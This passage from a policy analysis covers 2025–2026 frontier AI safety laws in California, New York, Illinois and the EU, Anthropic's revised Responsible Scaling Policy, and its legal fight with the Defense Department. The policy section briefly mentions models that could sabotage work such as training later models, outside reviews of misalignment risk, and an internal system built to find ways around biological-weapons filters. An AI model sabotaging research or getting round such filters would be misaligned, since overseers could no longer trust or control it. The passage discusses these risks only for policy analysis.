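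New York's law kept the 72-hour reporting deadline despite strong industry efforts to extend it to 15 days, the New York Law Journal (2025) noted. The state's Department of Financial Services also gained broad power to write further rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote. California's legislature had removed a similar but narrower power from SB 53.

### Illinois and compulsory audits

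On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law repeats California's wording for most of its definitions and for all ten subjects of the framework. Safety incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

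The new part is the audit. From January 1, 2028, when the duty to publish a framework also begins, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the procedure:

1. The developer chooses an auditor that has relevant technical expertise. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on what it finds.
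2. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied, any material departures from the rules, and the quality of its internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

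The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and does not test the model itself. If a company's framework commits it to testing each model for help with biological weapons, the auditor checks that the company ran the tests but does not have to judge whether they were any good. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming compliance with the companies' "own standards."

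Early in the Illinois session, OpenAI backed SB 3444, a bill that would have shielded developers from liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, while Anthropic opposed it (Fortune, 2026). Both companies publicly supported a different bill, SB 315, by the time the Illinois House passed it, according to a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

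Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and an advocacy group had also asked for changes. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that the resulting amendments clarified who could be an auditor, protected companies' confidential information and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

The trade associations objected mainly to the audits. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. CCIA (2026) raised similar concerns in asking Pritzker for a veto. They had a point, because when offshore drilling regulators began requiring outside audits, an industry body had a system for accrediting the auditors. Illinois requires only "demonstrated competence," and the developer picks and pays its own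 auditor. But a market for auditors may not develop until developers have to hire them, and the law allows 18 months for that.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The details of how to do this are mostly in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

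These duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the EU's AI Office can extend them to smaller models it considers dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that about 18 models were above the EU threshold in May 2026. The Code also covers risks that the state laws don't, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health or property.

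Some of the hardest arguments over the draft were about outside evaluation. Companies objected that requiring it went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework." In the final version, signers must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. The second exception matters because such experts are scarce, as the Illinois debate showed.

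The Code also contains a weaker version of the release ban that American governors rejected. Signers agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining model developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

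The EU has since delayed a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses of AI, until December 2027 and August 2028. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports this delay. It also warns that the companies' role in writing standards, and the discretion the rules leave them, could weaken the limits on AI systems that act on their own.

### Did the laws simply copy industry practice?

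The table compares six provisions with the claim that laws passed when they matched what companies did. Its second column draws partly on Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments.

| Provision | Did leading firms already do it? | Did industry oppose a mandate? | Did it become law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Most did | Trade groups opposed the bills; Anthropic supported SB 53 | Yes, in all three states; the EU Code also calls for a framework |
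| Risk assessment | Yes, unevenly | Mainly to publishing assessments of internal use | Yes; the states require companies to explain and summarize their assessments, and the EU requires the assessments themselves |
| Incident reports to government | Little public evidence | It wanted longer deadlines and narrower definitions | Yes: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 2 to 15 days in the EU |
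| Third-party evaluation | Some, on their own terms | Trade groups did; Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill | Illinois only, from 2028; the EU Code has exceptions |
| Ban on releasing too-dangerous models | They had promised it at Seoul | Yes | No US state; the EU Code lets signers judge |
| Ability to shut models down | Some promised a version in November 2026 | Yes | No |

The claim fits the first and last rows of the table well, but the rows between them less well. In the first, legislators said outright that they were copying the companies' frameworks. In the last, the shutdown requirement went well beyond what companies had promised in 2024, and it has not returned in the newer bills that Caroli and Mehta examined.

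Legislators in both California and New York passed bills that would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, which undercuts Caroli and Mehta's claim that strict bills "failed to gain traction." Both states would probably have such a ban today if legislators had been able to act without their governors. The pattern Caroli and Mehta describe therefore reflects the positions of two governors, and the people who lobbied them, more than what legislators would support.

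The release ban is also a problem for the claim, because it resembled the companies' own promise at Seoul to hold back models that were too dangerous, and the industry still opposed it. A bill that turned this promise into law should have been among the easier ones to pass. The opposition suggests that some companies may have made the promise to forestall a law.

A more charitable explanation is that a company could sincerely intend to hold back dangerous models and still not want to risk tens of millions of dollars if a judge disagreed with its decisions. At Seoul, each company kept the right to decide which risks were intolerable. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, the attorney general could have sued, and a court would have decided what was "unreasonable," perhaps with hindsight after a disaster. The fate of the bills does not show which explanation is right, and each could be true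 of some companies.

Incident reporting, by contrast, became law without much sign that companies were already doing it. Wang and colleagues had found little public evidence that companies shared information with government. New York then kept its 72-hour deadline over industry's objections, and Illinois copied it, but governments limited the burden by defining incidents narrowly.

### How much of an exception Illinois is

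Compulsory audits are the clearest case of a state requiring more than the industry already did. Some developers already let outsiders test their models, but they chose the testers and the terms. Illinois requires an audit every year, makes companies publish the results and fines those that refuse. California and New York had both considered similar requirements and dropped them. Read strictly, Caroli and Mehta's claim implies that Illinois would have dropped the audits from SB 315 too.

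Illinois's audit requirement is a smaller exception than it looks, however, because the audits check companies against their own frameworks rather than an outside standard of how safe a model should be. Two of the largest developers supported the bill, and one helped shape it. Caroli and Mehta acknowledge that Illinois kept the requirement, but they mostly treat it as a sign that states disagree about third-party evaluation.

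The evidence better supports a narrower version of their claim, that the three states made companies explain, report and in one case prove what they were doing, but left them to decide how much risk is acceptable. This is true of every provision that became law, but not of the release ban. The narrower claim doesn't explain why audits failed in California and passed in Illinois less than a year later, since both proposals left the standards to the companies.

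The obvious political difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI publicly backed the Illinois bill with the audits in it. Concern about AI's ability to find security flaws had also grown in the spring of 2026, and two states already had the rest of the law, so the audits were the main thing left to debate. It is impossible to tell from a single case which of these factors mattered most. Michigan may provide a second case, since a bill there also includes compulsory audits, but it is not close to passing.

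The sample is small. Hochul started from California's text and Illinois repeated most of it, so the three laws are closer to one law with two sets of amendments than to three separate tests. Caroli and Mehta suggest that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" in which other states moved toward it once it existed.

The laws copied the companies' practice of publishing safety frameworks, but that doesn't mean the frameworks were good or that companies followed them. Caroli and Mehta cite a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. In another assessment, by the nonprofit SaferAI, the best company scored 34 percent for risk management. A law requiring companies to do what their frameworks describe may be quite demanding for the weaker ones.

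### The same people in every room

Caroli and Mehta also argue that company frameworks, state bills and the EU Code "evolved together" from late 2023 to 2025 because many of the same people worked on all of them, so neither companies nor regulators simply copied the other. Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began work on the EU Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was vice chair of the Code's working group on transparency and coauthored the California report. State legislators coordinated with one another, many of the same advocacy groups took part on both continents, and the same few companies lobbied everywhere.

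The timing shows that the ideas in SB 53 came from government as well as companies. In 2023, two years before the law passed, the British government was asking companies for safety policies while Anthropic was publishing its own. Wiener introduced SB 1047 before most developers had a framework. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023.

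Shared authorship is a good explanation of why the texts use the same concepts, but it does not explain which provisions survived. Bengio supported SB 1047, including its release ban and shutdown requirement, and pressed for outside evaluation in Europe. If influence had depended only on who took part, more of those provisions would be in the final laws. Companies had more leverage than the advocates who proposed provisions, because they could tell a governor that a provision would drive AI development out of the state or hold back the industry.

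Copying explains the similarities among the American states better than coevolution does. It can account for Hochul's nearly verbatim proposal and the repeated definitions in Illinois without a network of experts. Coevolution is more useful for comparing the United States with Europe, where nobody copied a whole text and the scope of the rules still differs greatly.

Companies also wrote proposals for legislators. In 2025, while the main state bills were under discussion, Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework that it recommended as a basis for state, federal or international law. The framework was less demanding than SB 53, and according to Caroli and Mehta it lacked the requirement to protect model weights that all the other texts contained.

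Anthropic may have supported SB 53 to raise costs for its competitors, but only the larger ones, because the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still argued that it risked "squeezing out startups" because it regulates how companies develop AI. Brookings reported that Anthropic found the law's requirements largely in line with what it already did, so the company had little to lose from a law that made other large developers do the same.

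### What the laws have changed inside companies

The laws do not explain why most frameworks exist. The leading developers had published theirs by early 2025, some because they had promised to at Seoul and others even earlier. One clear exception is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published in December 2025, days before California's SB 53 took effect, to comply with that law. Even then, Anthropic already had a separate, longer-standing policy on the same risks.

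The larger changes probably come from duties that had no voluntary equivalent. California now receives regular confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Employees who handle safety are legally protected if they report a catastrophic danger. A company can be sued if its executives exaggerate how well it follows its framework. Since most of the big developers operate in California, Brookings expects them to apply the same practices throughout the country.

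Better evidence should be available soon. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. When a company changes its framework, the company's own justification will also show whether the law contributed to the change.

Illinois may already have affected what companies are willing to promise. The White House accord, which promised outside auditors, came less than three months after Pritzker signed SB 315. Large developers had to prepare for audits by 2028 anyway, so promising to start sooner was a smaller commitment than it would have been a year before. But the security incidents and political pressure that preceded the accord may be enough to explain the promise.

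Mandatory frameworks could also give companies a reason to promise less, as the FTC's rules on deception did for websites. A large AI developer can no longer protect itself by publishing nothing, but it can replace a firm commitment with a vague one. The California law requires only that it give a reason for the change within 30 days.

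## Anthropic's 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which other companies had used as a model for many of their own safety frameworks. Less than eight weeks earlier, California had begun requiring large AI developers to follow their frameworks. Anthropic had promised not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It kept its existing safeguards but withdrew the promise about future ones, arguing that a company that stopped alone would only leave AI development to less careful competitors.

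### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026) instead lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to use whatever its competitors do and, separately, those it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

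| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
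| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on its models' abilities and behavior and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research | Pursue security projects, log all critical AI development, and publish results for outside review | Make a strong argument that even state-backed users and the company's own chief executive could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe |

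The stronger security in the second row would protect a model's weights from theft by governments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund say that moving this security to the list of recommendations weakens Anthropic's future commitments. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

Anthropic now publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that it publicly grades itself on but says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty program combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026. Anthropic had met two other goals by April, one of which was only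 to launch some research projects.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case for accepting it depends heavily on the dangers that competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, must also approve the decision. An outside expert has to review a report only if it covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and its public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

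Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some circumstances. If it is about to build one powerful enough to double the pace of progress and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also wait if all its close competitors can make such a case and it cannot. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing in private, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them, but now starts with looser ones and tightens them if competitors adopt strict safeguards or if it is well ahead.

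Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had made the model safe. On February 10, Anthropic reported that its newest model had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult." Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing makes it look as if Anthropic relaxed the policy as a model approached the limit, although Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the new policy since February 2025, and Anthropic still published a report on the newest model's potential for sabotage.

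### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a capability threshold, the test results would persuade governments and competitors to act. It gives biology as an example of why this failed. By 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, because a model can know biology without being able to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity."

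A company can adopt safeguards while it is still unsure whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic did when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but persuading a government to restrict an entire industry takes positive evidence of danger. Karnofsky concluded that it had been a mistake to expect a single threshold that models would cross early enough to leave time to prevent serious risk but late enough to convince anyone else. Scientists had an easier time making the case for protecting the ozone layer because they could measure how much ozone had already been lost.

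The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its models. If it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop training new models. Karnofsky said he had felt great pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. The same problem can arise with any if-then commitment when the company that would bear the burden of acting also judges whether the condition has been met.

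### Anthropic's verdict on its influence

Anthropic counted several successes. The policy had made the company develop better safeguards, other companies had adopted similar frameworks (11 of them, by Williams and Freund's count), and California, New York and the EU had begun to require such documents. The claim about Anthropic's own safeguards is the easiest to believe. To filter out dangerous biology requests, the company had to change live products, handle complaints about false alarms and get help from teams with other priorities. Karnofsky thought it would not have managed this without something like the policy. The policy's influence on other companies and on laws is harder to establish, because governments were asking for frameworks from the start.

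Anthropic named two failures. The thresholds had done little to create agreement about risk, and the US federal government had moved slowly while shifting its attention to competitiveness and growth. The second complaint is partly out of date since the White House accord of September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. But the accord is not a law, and it followed hacking incidents and political pressure rather than a company's announcement that a model had reached a threshold.

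Anthropic also reported that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, and that some competitors now run similar filters. By Denicolò's and Karnofsky's reasoning, this should have made the safeguards easier to require of every company. Yet California, New York and Illinois all still let each company choose its own safeguards.

### Was the old promise binding?

Karnofsky had wanted the policy to inform regulation and had never counted on a pause. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the policy had always included an exception for competitors' behavior. But he accepted that readers could easily have mistaken it for a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

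The exception was much narrower at first. Williams and Freund trace it to a clause in the 2023 version about an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic had to press the US government to regulate. Both versions contained a real condition, but only in a footnote, while version 2.2 stated the "public commitment" in its opening lines.

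Critics objected that the new policy binds Anthropic to very little. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one. He thought mixing firm commitments with aspirations was fine in principle, but he found no firm commitments. That is slightly too harsh, since Anthropic does promise to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards, publish Risk Reports, and have an outsider check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. The critics' larger point is that Anthropic's board can change those promises too.

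There was already a small example in May 2025, when Anthropic amended its security standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3. The standard had exempted the company from protecting against sophisticated insiders only if they worked for a foreign state, and the amendment extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level. The argument may well be right, but the company was deciding how strict the standard would be just as it had to meet it.

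Karnofsky replied that the revision had taken a year of work, so the company could hardly revise the policy at will. He also thought rigid promises could do harm. Protecting models from the most capable governments might have required a pause of years. He expected that if Anthropic had paused alone, it would have looked alarmist and its competitors would have found it easier to raise money and recruit. He thought a unilateral pause might still be right someday, but he did not trust anyone to specify the circumstances in advance.

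Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and later invoke the exception, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. But they thought breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and they doubted that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect. Anthropic could also have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

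The revision is also in tension with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to hold back a model that was too dangerous. That promise contains no exception for a developer whose competitors are less careful.

Some people lost trust in Anthropic over the change, and others have since turned against it for different reasons. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." The article was about Anthropic's November stock market listing and its pursuit of AI that can improve itself, so the hostility it describes is not a response to the policy alone.

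### Later versions and the first outside reviews

Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it to. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

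One change in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose AI tools double the pace of progress, but progress would otherwise have halved because the easy discoveries had run out. Models would then improve as fast as before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold, because it wanted to detect runaway acceleration. The reasoning is defensible, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

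Anthropic also reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete Risk Report. Under Version 3.0, it had promised the report to all staff with regular clearance and relied on them to object if the public version left out too much. The new minimum is 200 people, and the company had more than 5,000 by November. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information as reasons for the change. Other staff still get a lightly redacted version.

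The Risk Reports have produced some unflattering information. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its February verdict. At least several of those months must have fallen under the old policy, so that policy's firmer wording had not ensured that the filters ran everywhere. It is less clear whether the gap broke the old policy, which allowed lighter controls for sufficiently trusted users.

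METR, which had helped devise such policies, reviewed parts of both reports, though the conditions for compulsory review did not prompt it to start. The first report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. On the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside reviewer can therefore agree with Anthropic's overall conclusion and still seriously dispute its judgment about its own thresholds.

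The terms of these reviews varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication of that October review or remove any passage, though it did neither. For a review the next month, METR could freely state its conclusions about the risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what METR could and could not discuss. Readers cannot fully check why METR agrees with Anthropic.

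### Clauses that depend on competitors

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports. Some had already left themselves room to weaken their promises. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

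These clauses predate version 3.0, so Anthropic's rewrite cannot have inspired them, although its earlier exception may have. They also weaken one another, because if each of three companies may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless release can free all three from their promises. Anthropic's new promises to match safer competitors are meant to have the opposite effect, but a company that requires strong evidence of its competitors' good behavior before acting may wait a long time.

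### When the law enforces a policy that the company writes

The state laws require a large developer to follow a framework it writes itself, so when the developer revises its framework, it also changes its legal duties.

A company could face a lawsuit in California if it released a model without a safeguard its framework required. If it first changed the safeguard from a requirement to a goal and published its reasons, the same release would not violate the framework, and an auditor in Illinois would have no violation to report. Under a framework like version 3.0, an auditor could check whether the company published Risk Reports on time and ran the filters it had promised, but missing a Roadmap goal would not be a violation.

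Anthropic's February revision probably did not directly change its duties in California, because the company uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the state's law. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic had called its targets "goals" to avoid violating the laws in California and New York. The separate document makes that motive less likely, and Karnofsky gave other reasons for the change. The drawback of keeping two documents is that a company can put its minimum commitments in the one the state enforces and its ambitions in the one it can revise freely.

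The offshore drilling rules had the opposite fault. They tied companies to an old edition of the industry's standard, but the industry could not loosen the law by publishing a weaker one. Under California's law, a company's obligations change automatically when it strengthens or weakens its own policy.

Forbidding companies to weaken their frameworks would create other problems. Williams and Freund think the documents have to change as models do, and a company that could never withdraw a promise would make fewer of them. If government set a minimum, companies could revise their own policies without reducing what the law requires. The EU has partly done this. The duty to reduce serious risks comes from its AI Act rather than from a company's framework, although signers of the Code of Practice still judge which risks are acceptable.

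Anthropic's own recommendations also go further than the state laws. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Williams and Freund thought a company that believed this should press harder for regulation. In November, Amodei published an outline for legislation that included compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may be used to improve itself.

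## Anthropic's limits on its own models and the US government's response in 2026

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic published its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to discuss two limits on the US military's use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work. Six weeks later, Anthropic kept its most capable model from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Officials were eager to cooperate on that model, and in June the White House set up a voluntary program for testing such models before release.

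### The two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, their terms of use were looser than other customers' and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always prohibited the two uses in dispute. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

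The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had not treated these terms as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and later signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

In fall 2025, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two.

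Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pentagon officials replied that private companies cannot dictate how the government uses technology in war, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

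Anthropic would have accepted the words "all lawful uses" if the law had clearly prohibited both uses. The company was using a contract to fill what it saw as a gap in the law, but a contract binds only one supplier's customers. Congress could set limits that apply no matter which company supplies the military, but so far the dispute has led to court rulings on procurement and no law on either use.

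At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin pointed out, the first threat implied that Anthropic endangered national security, and the second that it was essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

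### The penalties, and what rivals accepted

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Fortune (2026) noted that the government had historically reserved this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

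At least eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, ordered an end to their use of Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

Other AI developers accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater." He was describing a competitor's contract on the day his own company lost the same customer, so his judgment is poor evidence of how much protection OpenAI's terms provide.

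Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in a personal capacity. Four technology trade associations also filed in support, including the CCIA, which had opposed the AI safety laws in California and Illinois. The associations said they feared the government could treat their own members the same way, so their support is weak evidence that they agreed with Anthropic's two limits.

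### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws Hegseth had used go to different courts. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in late March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

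The law Lin had to apply defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. But the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and the government never explained why those tests would miss such tampering.

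Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech because they had mainly wanted to punish it for criticizing them in public. She struck down the designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The department could still buy AI from other suppliers.

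The 2018 law before the appeals court covers acts by "any person," and the majority read its key verbs broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. A company can do both with good intentions. The majority considered it irrelevant that Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, because Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves and the military will need new versions. On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

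Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must mean something hostile and deceptive, because the same definition also lists "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning to whichever company replaces Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

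The rulings' definitions are compatible because the two laws are worded differently, but the rulings conflict over the government's motive. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court, because he tied the penalty to the contract term. Michael's memo supports Lin, because he wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Anthropic's refusal may explain why the department dropped it as a supplier, but the government may have gone much further because of the company's publicity.

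The appeals court's decision kept Claude out of the department's systems, including work that contractors do on them. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower purpose. Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

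### The restricted release of Mythos

On April 7, during this litigation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity work. The model was not put on general sale. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as the people who maintain the software, and restricting access gave the maintainers a head start.

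Leading developers had promised at Seoul to hold back dangerous models, and Anthropic's decision on Mythos was an unusually visible example. Anthropic only partly withheld the model, though, since selected organizations received it immediately.

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. Lin cited news reports from around then that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies' use of the model, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had started deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then defending its claim that Anthropic's products were a national security risk. By then Lin had suspended one designation, but on April 8 the appeals court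 had declined to suspend the other.

### The executive order of June 2

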